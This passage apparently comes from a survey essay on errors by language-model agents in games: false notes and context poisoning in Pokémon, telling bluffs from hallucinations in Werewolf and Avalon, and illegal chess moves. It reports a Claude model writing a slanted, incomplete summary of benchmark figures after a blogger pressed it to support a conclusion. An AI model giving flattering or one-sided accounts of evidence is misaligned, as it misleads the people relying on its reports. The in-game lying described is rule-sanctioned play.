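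The technical report calls this "context poisoning" and says that once false information had spread through the goals and summaries, it could take a very long time to undo. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025), a commentary on the report, calls context poisoning a bigger problem than the original confusion about the tea. In another case, Gemini planned to enter a house and come out again because this might make a guard move.

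### What helped Gemini recover

Clearing the context doesn't remove mistakes that are also in the notes. Zhang's harness cleared the detailed history every 100 turns but kept the goals and summaries, so a false goal could survive. Clearing also limited the context's length, which helped because Gemini tended to repeat earlier actions instead of making new plans when the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens.

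The harness also used a second copy of Gemini as a critic, which reviewed the play every 25 turns and tried to point out hallucinations. But the technical report lists the critic, along with goal-setting, among the causes of Gemini's fixations. The critic was the same model and read the same context, including any false notes, so it could easily make the same mistake about the tea.

Reading the true state from the game's memory was more dependable for the facts it covered, such as the layout of the map, but a correct map does not include what a guard wants. Gemini read the screen poorly, and when Zhang removed the images for part of the game, it played about as well from the text alone.

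For the second game, Zhang told Gemini to play as a complete newcomer and disregard what it knew about Pokémon. According to the technical report, this seemed to work at least partly, as Gemini avoided several hallucinations about other versions. The instruction may also have kept it from using some useful knowledge.

The second game took half as long, but that is weak evidence that the new instruction helped, because Zhang had also changed the harness throughout the first game and the second used a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to the project's page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), Zhang sometimes intervened in the first game to improve the agent's general reasoning, and once told it that it had to talk to a character twice to get a key. Separating these effects would require running the same model several times with only one thing changed.

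### Newer models

Newer models are much better at finishing these games. Zhang later raced Gemini 3 Pro against Gemini 2.5 Pro in Pokémon Crystal, a longer game. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*, Gemini 3 Pro won all 16 badges and beat the final opponent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro won four. The newer model may still have written just as many false notes but recovered from them sooner.

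Accounts from 2026 suggest that the underlying problem persists. *on getting unstuck*, an essay on Claude's attempts at Pokémon, credits much of the progress to smarter models but says Claude "still got stuck a lot". The essay, which draws on examples chosen by Claude Opus 4.7, lists wrong assumptions as a common cause.

Models also still use knowledge from outside the game. The blogger behind *The Brave Wanderer* had Claude Fable 5 play Pokémon FireRed and found that it wrote down "Oak's Parcel", an item in the game, 141 turns before the game showed it. The blogger then moved the model to a fan-made game released in January 2026, whose map it could not have memorised.

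The notes about the parcel and the tea both probably came from the model's training, but only the parcel note was correct. A harness could catch such notes by checking whether each item the agent writes down has already appeared in the game. This check would have flagged both notes, so it would work better as a prompt to verify a note than as a reason to delete it.

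## Werewolf and Avalon: telling a contradiction from a bluff

Any false note an agent writes while playing Pokémon is a mistake, because the agent has nobody to deceive. In the party games Werewolf and Avalon, some players have to lie to win, so researchers cannot measure errors by counting false statements. Early language-model agents often played these games badly. Some gave away their secret roles, and others forgot which roles they had claimed.

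### Hidden roles, discussion and votes

In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves and the rest try to find them. The werewolves know each other, while everyone else knows only their own role. Each night, the werewolves choose someone to kill, the seer learns whether one player is a werewolf, and the doctor (a guard in some versions) protects one player. In the morning, everyone learns who died, and the survivors discuss their suspicions and vote to eliminate one player. The villagers' side wins if it eliminates all the werewolves. In most versions, the werewolves win once they make up half of the remaining players.

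Avalon also has a secret minority, the Evil players, who know each other. A leader proposes a team to go on a quest, and all the players discuss the proposal and vote on it. If they approve the team, its members vote secretly on whether the quest succeeds, and a single vote for failure makes it fail. Good wins after three successful quests and Evil after three failures. The full game adds Merlin, a Good player who knows who is Evil, and the Assassin, an Evil player who can still win at the end by identifying Merlin.

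A game engine can reject a vote for a dead player, but it can't determine whether "I am a villager" is a mistake. The claim is false when a werewolf makes it, but it is probably good play, since admitting to being a werewolf is usually a blunder.

### When is a false statement an error?

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games*, built a Werewolf agent on GPT-3.5 and proposed a way to tell bluffs from hallucinations. They count a reply as a hallucination if it conflicts with itself or with the situation it responds to. Lying about one's role or inventing evidence against another player doesn't count, since good human players do both. One of their examples of a hallucination is "As the villager, I verified that Player 1 is a werewolf", which contradicts itself because only the seer can verify a role. In another, the moderator asks an agent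 whom it wants to protect, and the agent answers that it chooses to kill Player 1.

The first example is an error because the villager claims the seer's power and a role without that power at the same time. It would be the same error if a werewolf made it. If the villager had said "I am the seer, and Player 1 is a werewolf", that would also have been false, but other players might have believed it. A villager could have a good reason to say it, such as drawing the werewolves' next attack away from the real seer. Similarly, in Avalon, ordinary Good players often pretend to have secret information so that Evil will mistake them for Merlin, according to *AVALONBENCH* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2023). A villager who claims the seer's power is therefore not necessarily hallucinating.

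Xu, Wang and colleagues describe a harder case. A seer who had learned that Player 1 was a werewolf told the others that it had noticed Player 1 "talking active". The seer could not have heard anyone at night, so it invented the observation. The researchers count this as a bluff because the seer shared its suspicion without revealing its role. In another game, an ordinary villager opened the first discussion by saying that Player 1 "was very quiet during the night". Villagers can't hear anything at night either, and this one had no secret to protect. Both statements could fall under the exception for invented evidence, but the villager's looks much more like a hallucination.

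Telling a bluff from an accidental contradiction requires evidence of the speaker's purpose. Xu, Wang and colleagues suggest asking a werewolf why it described itself as a villager. In their example, it answers that it is working with its teammate and does not want to reveal its identity. They call this strong evidence of a bluff, but the agent can see from the question that it is a werewolf and has posed as a villager. It could easily make up a reason, even if the original statement had been an accident. Private reasoning that the agent wrote before it spoke would be better evidence.

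Whether other players can check a statement also helps to tell an error from a bluff. Everyone in Avalon can see who went on a failed quest, so a lie about this is easy to expose and rarely worth telling. Nobody can directly check a claimed role or the result of a night action, so bluffs about these are more useful. A false statement about the public record is therefore more likely to be an error than one about hidden information. Self-contradictions are usually errors too, because they ruin the bluff, but a player may also drop a bluff on purpose.

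### Roles given away and forgotten

Light and colleagues ran 60 games of Avalon in which GPT-3.5 played every role. The Evil players frequently revealed themselves, despite instructions not to. In one game, the Assassin proposed a team of itself and Player 1, praised Player 1's dedication "to the cause of Evil" and said that together they would make the quest fail. Player 1 was Good and refused. The Assassin had revealed its own side and misidentified Player 1, even though its prompt listed the Evil players.

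Merlin seems to have been easy to identify too. In a separate test, GPT-3.5 played the Assassin against programs that followed fixed rules. Without discussion, it identified Merlin in 8% of its attempts. When a language model wrote messages for the other players, GPT-3.5 was right in 67%, twice the rate expected from random guessing. Light and colleagues suspect that the models quickly gave away their identities when they talked, though this result comes from only 30 games.

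A likely cause of these leaks appears in *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), where the prompt asked for private reasoning and a public statement in the same reply. An agent playing a werewolf had to reason as a werewolf and then immediately write as a villager, and its private thoughts sometimes ended up in the statement. After writing "As a Werewolf, my goal is", a model is more likely to continue from that point of view.

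The same agents also contradicted their own bluffs. In the researchers' example, a werewolf claims to be the Doctor on the first day, then says on the second that it has no information about the night, though a real Doctor would at least know whom it had tried to save. Either statement might be a sensible bluff on its own, but making both reveals that the speaker is lying.

The agent's memory may have contributed to this. Before each decision, the agent organised the history into a record and removed statements that it had not cited as evidence about another player's role. Its own claim to be the Doctor is not evidence about anyone else's role, so it could have been removed, while the prompt still gave the agent's true role. This explanation is an inference that Xu, Yu and colleagues did not test. If it is right, a short list of the agent's public claims would help, just as a list of promises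 might have helped Cicero.

### Separate calls and several drafts

To reduce leaks, Xu, Yu and colleagues suggest generating the reasoning and the statement in two separate calls to the model, but they did not test this. The second call would still need a plan, but a harness could pass on only the cover story, such as "claim to be a villager and accuse player 2", and leave out that the player is a werewolf. This would require an extra call for every speech, and the speech could not draw on secret information that the plan left out.

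The method they did test had the model write three possible statements, one at a time, with an instruction to make each strategically different from the others. A small neural network then compared the statements with the situation and picked one. The network was trained by reinforcement learning, mainly with a reward of 100 points for winning a game and a penalty of 100 for losing.

The researchers say that this significantly reduced leaks and lessened the contradictions, but they give no rates for either. When the agents wrote three drafts of each statement and used the network to choose one, they won 70% of games as werewolves and 30% as villagers. When they wrote only one draft but still used the network for votes and night actions, they won 66% and 28%. These differences are small and could be due to chance.

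Choosing among drafts helps only if at least one of them is good. If one draft in ten revealed the agent's role, and the drafts were independent, all three would reveal it only once in 1,000 speeches. But the drafts come from the same model with the same memory. If the memory no longer includes the Doctor claim, all three may contradict it. The network is also trained to win games, which does little to discourage contradictions that the other players fail to notice. Cicero's filters also chose among drafts, but their classifiers were trained on examples of nonsense.

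### Summaries and personas

A Werewolf agent has to remember several days of discussion. When Xu, Wang and colleagues removed the part of the prompt that listed important earlier messages, their agent could treat a dead player as alive or forget a role that someone had already revealed. Their full system scored each message, with 5 points for the agent's own role and 4 for an elimination, for example, and kept the highest-scoring ones.

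Newer systems often use summaries instead. Tanaka, Kaneko and colleagues built agents for a 2024 contest using GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo, which they describe in *Enhancing Consistency of Werewolf AI through Dialogue Summarization and Persona Information* (2026). At the end of each day, a model summarises what each player claimed, whom they suspected and why, and any contradictions in their statements. On later days, the agent receives this summary in place of that day's full discussion, along with the current day's messages.

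Each agent also has a persona, a short description of a character with a few sample lines. The villagers and the seer speak as a proud king, the werewolf as a cheerful 17-year-old footballer, and the possessed, a human role that wins with the werewolf, as a lonely schoolboy who stammers. The personas are meant to stop an agent from copying the others' tone or drifting from its own. But because they depend on the role, an opponent who played several games against these agents could learn that the footballer is always the werewolf.

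The evidence that this approach improves consistency is weak. Tanaka and colleagues analyse one game between their own agents and conclude that the agents were consistent. They neither compare it with a game played without summaries or personas nor count contradictions over many games. The game also ended on the second day, so the agents had little to remember.

The log also contains errors. On the first day, the seer voted against the werewolf because of its "silence and lack of contribution", although the werewolf had just asked the seer a direct question. On the second day, the werewolf confessed its role, and the possessed agreed to help it vote out the last villager. The possessed then justified its vote by saying it suspected the villager of being a werewolf. Both errors occurred in voting statements, which GPT-3.5-turbo wrote, while the stronger GPT-4-turbo wrote the rest of the discussion.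 A better model might have avoided them without any change to the summaries.

On the second day, a villager addressed another player as the seer. The researchers take this to show that the villager remembered the first day's discussion, and it is their main evidence for the summaries. But that player was the possessed, and the villager had already helped vote out the real seer. The summary may have preserved the claim accurately, but remembering what someone said doesn't help an agent decide whether to believe it.

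The same game shows why a detector can't treat every reversal as an error. The possessed claimed to be the seer on the first day and admitted on the second that it had lied. It confessed as instructed, because it and the werewolf could now outvote the only remaining villager, and the plan worked. Unlike the werewolf that forgot it was supposed to be the Doctor, the possessed acknowledged its earlier claim and gained by withdrawing it.

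### An Avalon agent that tracks suspicion separately

In *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025) largely avoided using the language model to work out who is Evil. They illustrate why with a five-player game in which two players are Evil. Alice and Bob go on one quest, Carol and Dave go on another, and both quests fail. Each team must include one of the two Evil players, so Eve must be Good. Two smaller versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 failed to deduce this, and the sample answer gives every player a 50% chance of being Evil.

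The GRAIL agent uses a factor graph, a network that connects uncertain facts through rules and probabilities. One rule requires exactly two of the six players to be Evil. A small neural network, trained on the moves from over 100,000 human games, uses the teams, votes and quest results to estimate how likely each player is to be Evil. The graph combines these estimates into an overall level of suspicion for each player.

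The language model contributes what it learns from the conversation. For each player, it says whether the latest messages should make GRAIL more suspicious, less suspicious or neither. The graph then starts its calculation with a probability that player j is Evil of

P(j is Evil) = 0.5 + β, 0.5 − β or 0.5

where β is small early in the game and grows as evidence accumulates. The researchers set a lower β for small models, whose judgements were less accurate. GRAIL generally approves a team only if each member is more likely to be Good than Evil, and the language model receives the levels of suspicion when it writes a message.

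GRAIL plays only Good roles, in a version of Avalon without Merlin, so it has little reason to lie. A false statement it makes about the game is therefore almost certainly an error, which makes its hallucinations much easier to count.

### Counting hallucinations with a language-model judge

Rahimirad and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as a judge to count hallucinations. They gave it a player's message and a record of the game, including earlier teams, votes and quest results. They instructed it to list the factual claims in the message, ignoring opinions and speculation, and to compare each claim with the record. If a claim is ambiguous and one reasonable reading fits the record, the judge should accept the claim. The judge then explains its findings and answers "hallucination", "uncertain" or "no hallucination".

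In one example, a player called Kira writes of Jane that the last round "was a fail with her in". According to the game record, only Paul and Sam went on that quest, so the judge reports a hallucination. It ignores Kira's remark that Paul is a good choice, because that is an opinion.

The researchers applied the judge to the Good players' messages in 40 games for each model. They compared GRAIL, which ran on Meta's Llama 3.1 models, with agents that used DeepSeek-R1 for everything.

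| Model size | GRAIL with Llama 3.1 | DeepSeek-R1 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Largest (405 and 671 billion parameters) | 9.2% | 20.1% |
| 70 billion | 17.0% | 20.5% |
| 8 billion | 25.4% | 32.6% |

With the largest models, this amounts to 2.6 flagged messages per game for a team of four GRAIL agents and 5.8 for a team using DeepSeek-R1. The difference at 70 billion parameters is small enough to be due to chance.

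The comparison doesn't show that the factor graph caused the improvement, because the agents also used different language models and prompts. GRAIL's prompt contained the results of earlier quests and only the current round's chat, while the other agents received a detailed log of the game. The shorter prompt may have made the facts easier to find.

The judge also makes mistakes. It matched the human labels on 95 of 100 messages, wrongly flagged four and missed one hallucination. The researchers had used the same 100 messages to choose the best of several prompts, so the judge is probably somewhat less accurate on new messages.

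Even a few false alarms matter when hallucinations are rare. Suppose that 20 of the 100 messages contained a hallucination, a number the paper does not give. The judge would then have missed 5% of the hallucinations and wrongly flagged 5% of the other messages. If the true rate is r, it would report a rate of

0.95r + 0.05(1 − r)

GRAIL's reported rate of 9.2% would mean a true rate of about 4.7%, so roughly half of its flagged messages would be false alarms. DeepSeek-R1's reported 20.1% would mean about 16.8%. GRAIL's advantage would then be larger than reported, but this estimate depends on only five mistakes by the judge.

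The judge also misses some kinds of error by design. Its record contains the events of the game but not the earlier chat, so it can't detect a denial or a contradiction between two messages. During the first quest's discussion, it also has to ignore all claims about players' behaviour, on the grounds that nothing has happened yet to support them. But a player who says then that Mia has been reliable is making up evidence, which is arguably a hallucination.

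Using this judge on Evil players would be harder. It is instructed to count any statement that contradicts the players' roles as a hallucination, so it would have to flag every disguise if it were given the secret roles. Given only public events, it would allow the disguises but miss the werewolf's contradiction about being the Doctor. It would also need the speaker's earlier claims and a way to recognise a deliberate confession like the one by the possessed.

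### How people rated the Avalon agent

Rahimirad and colleagues also tested GRAIL against people. They recruited 44 students for 15 sessions of two games each. In each game, two people played Evil and one played Good alongside three AI agents. The agents were GRAIL in one game and OpenAI's o4-mini in the other, in random order.

The participants did not know they were playing with AI. Two groups played in the same room at the same time, so each participant could see enough people for a six-player game. The agents were instructed to write informally, like college students, and the software added delays to imitate typing. Some participants noticed non-human players anyway. Elsewhere, the paper says people could easily detect GRAIL because its messages were repetitive.

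Good won 10 of 15 games with GRAIL and 4 of 15 with o4-mini. The difference is large, but with so few games it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054).

After each game, participants rated the Good players from 1 to 5 on how helpful their comments were and how much they had contributed to the team's success. For helpfulness, the Evil players gave GRAIL an average of 3.9, the human Good players 3.6 and o4-mini 3.0. The human Good players, who rated only their AI teammates, gave GRAIL 3.7 and o4-mini 3.4. GRAIL scored significantly higher than o4-mini on both questions, but significantly higher than the human players only on helpfulness.

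The ratings do not show that GRAIL made fewer false statements to people. The researchers measured hallucinations only in games between agents, and mostly with different models. GRAIL's team also won more often, which may have raised participants' ratings of its comments.

### One trace for speech, votes and rejected actions

To tell whether a statement was a bluff, we need to know what the agent knew at the time and what it did next. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a nine-player Werewolf system that keeps this information together.

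The engine stores the true roles and sends each agent only what its role allows it to know. When an agent replies, a parser extracts the speech, vote or night action. Another program removes or rejects text that reveals a hidden role, mentions being an AI or looks like private reasoning. A validator then checks the action against the rules. If parsing or validation fails, the software chooses a safe legal action where it can and records the substitution.

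The system links all of this to one decision trace, which records the agent's role, the phase of the game, a summary of its input, the extracted action, the number of retries and whether the software had to choose a replacement action. A separate log stores the speeches, votes, night actions and deaths. So researchers can see whether a witch decided not to use her poison or the software skipped the action after an invalid reply. The poker simulator that silently changes illegal actions to calls or folds hides this difference.

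In 200 games with 11,724 decisions, the software replaced 28 actions, or 0.24%. Gao and colleagues report that the text check intercepted one piece of private reasoning and that no revealed role or private reasoning got past it. But a text check may miss less direct leaks, such as a werewolf mentioning something that only werewolves know without naming its role.

The system also keeps an estimate of how likely each player is to have each role, based only on what the agent could know. It can flag decisions that don't fit the estimate, such as a vote for someone other than the main suspect. The researchers divide these decisions into harmful mistakes, justified decisions based on other evidence, and strategic moves, such as a werewolf voting against its teammate to avoid suspicion. They have not yet tested whether people or programs can reliably sort decisions into these groups.

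The villagers' side won 39% of games when the agents were shown the estimates and 20.5% when they were not, but the reason is unclear. The agents' choices matched the top recommendation only about 21% of the time. The villagers' side also won more often when only the werewolves received the estimates (31%) than when only the villagers' side did (25%), though these two rates come from smaller sets of games and the difference between them could be due to chance.

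The estimates are of players' roles and do not measure whether a speech is consistent with earlier ones. Gao and colleagues suggest extracting contradictions from the discussion in future work. For now, a researcher could use the records to put a werewolf's claim to be the Doctor next to its speech from the next day, but a person or another program would still have to notice any conflict.

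## Chess: illegal moves and losing track of the board

Illegal chess moves are much easier to count than contradictions in Werewolf because a game engine can detect them. Researchers have counted them over thousands of games. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, made a legal move on its first attempt only about 48% of the time, while the best models of late 2026 do so more than 99% of the time. The rate also depends on whether the model receives a record of the moves, a diagram of the board or a list of the legal moves.

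### Why legality depends on the whole board

A chess piece may not pass through other pieces (except for the knight, which jumps), and no move may leave the player's own king under attack. The second rule can make a move illegal because of pieces that have nothing to do with it. Consider this opening:

1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5 d6 4. d4

White has just moved a pawn to d4, and Black's knight on c6 cannot legally take it because the knight is pinned. Black's last move moved a pawn off d7, so only the knight now stands on the diagonal between White's bishop on b5 and Black's king on e8. A model may well answer "Nxd4" anyway, because knights capture on d4 in a great many games.

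One move earlier, with the pawn still on d7, the knight could have moved freely. If Black now puts a bishop on d7, the knight can move again on the next turn. The knight stays on c6 throughout, and there is no reference to it in the text "d6".

A model that receives only the list of moves has to follow every piece from its starting square to find the pin. Many harnesses also provide the position in a notation called FEN, which describes the board row by row, with capital letters for White's pieces and digits for runs of empty squares. The top four rows of this position are:

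`r1bqkbnr/ppp2ppp/2np4/1B2p3`

The bishop is on the second square of the fourth row, the knight on the third square of the third row, and the king on the fifth square of the first row. The fourth square of the second row is empty. These four squares form a diagonal on a board, but in the text they are scattered among other characters, and the model has to count through the digits to find them.

A model can therefore play an illegal move because it tracks the pieces incorrectly, or because it tracks them correctly but fails to rule out a move that is illegal in that position.

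### Evidence of an internal board

Some language models keep track of a board internally. Researchers test for this with a probe, a small program that learns to read information from the numbers inside a model as it processes text. If a probe can identify the piece on each square when the model has been given only a list of moves, the model must have computed at least part of the position.

Researchers first found internal representations of the board in models trained on the board game Othello. In 2024, Adam Karvonen found one in a small model trained only on records of chess games. When Karvonen edited that representation, the model's moves changed to suit the edited position, which is good evidence that the model used it to choose moves.

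Results for general models are less consistent than for these specialised ones, and a model's general ability doesn't reliably predict how well it follows a chess game. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a 2023 OpenAI model that was not designed for chess, made legal moves at the first attempt 99.6% of the time over 118 games. GPT-4, which was better at most other tasks, did so 86.9% of the time over 204 games.

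### More than 50 models against a random player

In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) tested over 50 models in a setting that should have made it easy to play legal moves. Each model played 30 games as Black against a program that moved at random. This opponent is very weak, but its moves soon lead to positions unlike those in human games, so a model can't rely on familiar sequences for long.

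On each turn, the model could choose from three actions: see the board, list the legal moves, or make a move. It did not receive the earlier moves and did not need them, because it could ask for the current position at any time.

If the harness could not find an action in the model's reply, it responded that the action was invalid and repeated the three options. If the model chose an illegal move, the harness returned the error "Failed to make move: illegal uci" with the move and the current position in FEN. UCI is the notation for moves, where "e7e5" means from e7 to e5. The message did not identify the rule the move broke. A model lost the game after three failed attempts, or after ten exchanges without a move.

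The table shows how the games ended.

| Model | Lost through invalid actions or too many exchanges | Drawn | Won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 reasoning models | 24.4% | 30.2% | 45.4% |
| Average of 29 other models | 71.9% | 24.6% | 0.7% |
| o3 (medium reasoning) | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.0% | 16.7% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 0% | 96.7% | 0% |

The few remaining games ended when the random player gave checkmate. The averages leave out another 35 models that never finished a game, so they make the models look better than they were.

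Qwen2.5-Max never lost through invalid actions, but it couldn't checkmate an opponent that moved at random, and nearly all its games were draws. DeepSeek-R1 won 7 of its 30 games but lost 18 because it failed to produce a valid action.

Many of the errors had little to do with chess. Per 1,000 moves, the models averaged 123 replies without a usable action and 75 illegal moves. Kolasani and colleagues attribute most of the unusable replies to models that wrote too much and ignored the required format. They class the illegal moves as hallucinations because a model sometimes retrieved the list of legal moves and then chose a move that was not on it.

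The researchers also combined models. In one experiment, DeepSeek-R1 and two copies of GPT-4.1 Mini each proposed a reply, and another model from the GPT-4.1 family wrote the final one. Every game then ended normally, and the score rose from 32% to 63%, counting a draw as half a win. A similar group with Gemini 2.5 Pro raised that model's score from 42% to 79%. None of the non-reasoning models they tried in these groups won a game on their own, so the reasoning models had probably been finding good moves but failing to give them in a form the harness accepted.

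### What a list of legal moves changes

When Kolasani and colleagues removed the option to list the legal moves, Grok 3 Mini's score against the random player fell from 63% to 37%, and o4-mini's fell from 95% to 87%. Both models used their lowest reasoning setting and still received the position in FEN. With only 30 games per test, o4-mini's drop could be due to chance, but Grok 3 Mini clearly depended on the list.

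o4-mini's score also depended on how the harness presented the board. It scored 73% in the standard test, which showed the board as a grid of chess symbols. Replacing the grid with FEN raised the score to 95%. Keeping the grid but including the legal moves in every prompt, so that the model didn't have to ask for them, raised it to 93%.

A far larger effect appears in accounts of *ChessBench* (2026), a public benchmark of language models' chess. A list of legal moves reportedly raised one Claude Opus model's rate of legal moves from 8% to 73%. These figures come from a summary that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote for the blog post *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026). The summary omits which Opus model was tested, how many moves it made and what it received besides the list. It is also not neutral, because the blogger had pressed Claude to support a claim that language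 models fall short of competent human players.

The 8% figure is hard to reconcile with other results. *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024) gave models 1,000 puzzles, and even the old Claude 3 Opus made illegal moves in only 46% of them. In full games, later Opus models have made legal moves on the first attempt at least 88% of the time, even without reasoning first.

The figures may count games without an illegal move, not individual moves. A model that makes legal moves 94% of the time would complete about 8% of 40-move games without an error, and one at 99.2% would complete about 73%. This is only a guess, but it would make the reported figures consistent with the others.

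A list of legal moves spares the model from both tracking the position and applying the rules to it, so the experiment can't establish the summary's conclusion that language models lack an adequate internal model of the board. A model that tracked every piece correctly but overlooked the pin on c6 would also benefit from the list. The summary acknowledges this later. In the LLM CHESS experiment, o4-mini scored 87% with a correct position and no list, so having the correct position was nearly enough for that model.

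ChessBench also has a coherence score, which the summary defines as

coherence = (share of moves that are legal) × (share of games with no illegal move)

In July 2026, GPT-5.4 had the highest coherence score, 0.915, and Claude Fable 5 had 0.764. If games last 40 moves and errors are independent, almost all moves were legal, about 99.8% for GPT-5.4 and 99.3% for Claude Fable 5. According to the summary, at most 8.5% of games played by "the best model" can have ended in an illegal move. That limit is based on GPT-5.4's score. Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated the strongest player in the summary, scored 0.810, so its limit is 19%.

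(An unrelated dataset has the same name. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, released a ChessBench of 10 million games for training specialised chess models.)

Developers can also give a language model a component that can already read the board. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026) describes Queen, which combines a small language model with a network from the chess program Leela Chess Zero. Queen has a grandmaster-level rating of 2697. Without the network, the language model is rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games. Because the network also evaluates moves, we can't tell from this drop how much of the language model's weakness comes from misreading the board.

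### Updating the board and listing the legal moves

Testing the two problems individually is a better way to separate them. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) did this for chess and 34 other games in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*. In general game playing, a program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game in a formal language and must play from those rules alone. The researchers gave the rules to four models and compared their answers with those of an exact simulator.

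In one task, the model was given a position and a move and had to produce the next position. In another, it had to list every legal move. Two longer tasks began at the start of the game. In one, the model had to work out the position after five given moves, and in the other, it had to choose five legal moves itself and then give the resulting position. The table shows how often the strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave a completely correct answer.

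| Task | Chess | Average of 35 games |
|---|---|---|
| Next position after one move | 85% | 96% |
| List of all legal moves | 15% | 84% |
| Position after five given moves | 65% | 73% |
| Five moves of its own choice and the resulting position | 10% | 65% |

Gemini was therefore much better at working out what a move did than at finding every legal move. The chess scores are all multiples of 5%, which suggests only about 20 positions per task, but a gap between 85% and 15% is too large to be chance.

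The 15% does not mean that Gemini would play an illegal move 85% of the time. The researchers also measured how far each answer Y′ overlapped with the correct answer Y:

overlap = |Y ∩ Y′| / |Y ∪ Y′|

The overlap is the number of moves in both lists, divided by the number in at least one of them. If a position has 30 legal moves and the model lists 27 of them and nothing else, the overlap is 90%, but the answer still counts as wrong. An answer with any illegal move scored zero. Gemini's average overlap on chess was 78%, so at most 22% of its answers scored zero. Most of the others must have left out legal moves without adding illegal ones. A player needs only one legal move, so leaving some out may lead to worse play but not to an illegal move.

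The last task shows that a model can also make legal moves while losing track of the board. Gemini's average overlap was 92%, and any sequence with an illegal move again scored zero, so at most about one sequence in twelve contained an illegal move. But nine out of ten final positions had at least one mistake. Some of these mistakes may have been minor, such as a wrong record of which side could still castle. Such details rarely matter in the opening, but getting them wrong could lead to an illegal move later in the game.

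Świechowski and colleagues also tested whether the models relied on familiar words by replacing names in the rules, such as "cell" and "capture", with random strings, numbered placeholders or unrelated nouns like "chair". With the original names, Gemini gave the correct position after five moves in 73% of tests across all the games. This fell to 64% with random strings, 58% with placeholders and 52% with unrelated nouns. So Gemini could often follow rules that looked unlike anything in its training data, but misleading words made this harder.

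Some errors came from rules that the models supplied themselves. The written rules of a game called *farmers* left out what happens to a player's old goods when the player buys a different kind. The models made the common-sense assumption that the old goods disappeared, and gave positions that were wrong under the actual rules. This error resembles Gemini's search for the tea in Pokémon. When the researchers asked Gemini whether the rules of *farmers* contained mistakes, it pointed out the omission.

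### When the opponent's move is illegal

Software checked the moves in all these tests, but when two chatbots play by exchanging messages, each may have to check the other's moves. In early 2025, the chess YouTuber Levy Rozman (GothamChess) showed a game in which DeepSeek made an illegal move against ChatGPT, which played on as if the move were legal. Rozman presented the game as comedy, and his audience seems to have taken it that way. Cicero's opponents had more reason to suspect drunkenness or deceit, because they thought they were negotiating with a person and their own positions were at stake.

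ChatGPT's acceptance of the move is easier to explain than the move itself. Almost every move in a published game is legal, so training on game records does little to teach a model to question the latest one. Cicero's imitation model had a similar weakness, and treated a message of thanks as evidence of an agreement that had never been made. A model may also update the board without checking whether the move was legal. Gemini was good at updating the board in the general game playing tests. Nobody has tested these explanations on the ChatGPT game.

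Once a model accepts an illegal move, the two players may be tracking different positions. If a bishop has been captured on one player's board but remains on the other's, a move can be legal on one board and illegal on the other. More errors then become likely, even if each model follows its own board perfectly.

A researcher could test whether a model notices illegal moves by inserting them into the opponent's side of the game and recording how often the model objects. Some should look familiar, such as a knight capture on d4, and others should be obviously impossible. The test would also need legal but unusual moves to measure false alarms.

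### From 2024 to the newest models

Early models made illegal moves even when they had to find only one move. In the 2024 puzzle test, GPT-4o made an illegal move in 12.7% of puzzles and GPT-4 in 18.3%.

Full games were harder. In *Personal evaluation of LLMs, through chess*, Karthik Tadepalli, a strong amateur, played one game against each of the major models when o3 and o4-mini were new. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 completed a game without a hallucination, and DeepSeek-R1 lost so quickly that it had little chance to hallucinate. Grok 3 lasted only four moves before hallucinating. o4-mini played almost perfectly and had the better position until it lost track of the game after 15 moves.

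In August 2025, Kaggle held a chess contest between language models. The Spectator's chess columnist reported that most games ended in checkmate instead of disqualification, though the play was "woeful". The *LLM Chess* leaderboard, which continues the project by Kolasani and colleagues, describes 2025 as the year reasoning models mastered both its instructions and the game. That September, Saplin wrote in *Can LLMs Play Chess?* that models like GPT-5 could beat an average chess.com player.

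The newest models are much stronger at chess than earlier ones. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues had 13 earlier models play over 800 games, and none could beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates amateur players. In late 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon is rated well above Maia-1900, a much stronger version of the program.

The table gives the latest results from a public ranking of language models at chess. The models receive the position in FEN, a diagram, the earlier moves and their own previous reasoning, but no list of legal moves. After an illegal move, a model gets one more try, and a second illegal move loses the game. The percentages count only first attempts.

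| Model and reasoning setting | Released | Games | Legal at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | November 2026 | 13 | 99.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (medium) | October 2026 | 36 | 99.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | September 2026 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (high) | September 2026 | 4 | 98.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | November 2026 | 11 | 98.2% |

A model that makes legal moves 98.2% of the time would still attempt an illegal move in about half of 40-move games if errors were independent. Each model played only 4 to 61 games, so the exact ranking may change, but illegal moves are now clearly rare for all of them.

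Humans also make illegal moves. The ranking took its penalty for them from the rules of the international chess federation, which would have little reason to include one if people never made such moves. The ChessBench summary nevertheless claims that no competent human makes them.

Much of the improvement comes from letting models reason before they answer, so they can write out the position and check a move. GPT-5 made no illegal moves in 22 games at its medium reasoning setting. With reasoning turned off, only 91.2% of its first attempts were legal over 54 games. Reasoning raised the average cost of a game from two cents to $2.51.

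## Text-game tournaments: what happens after an invalid action

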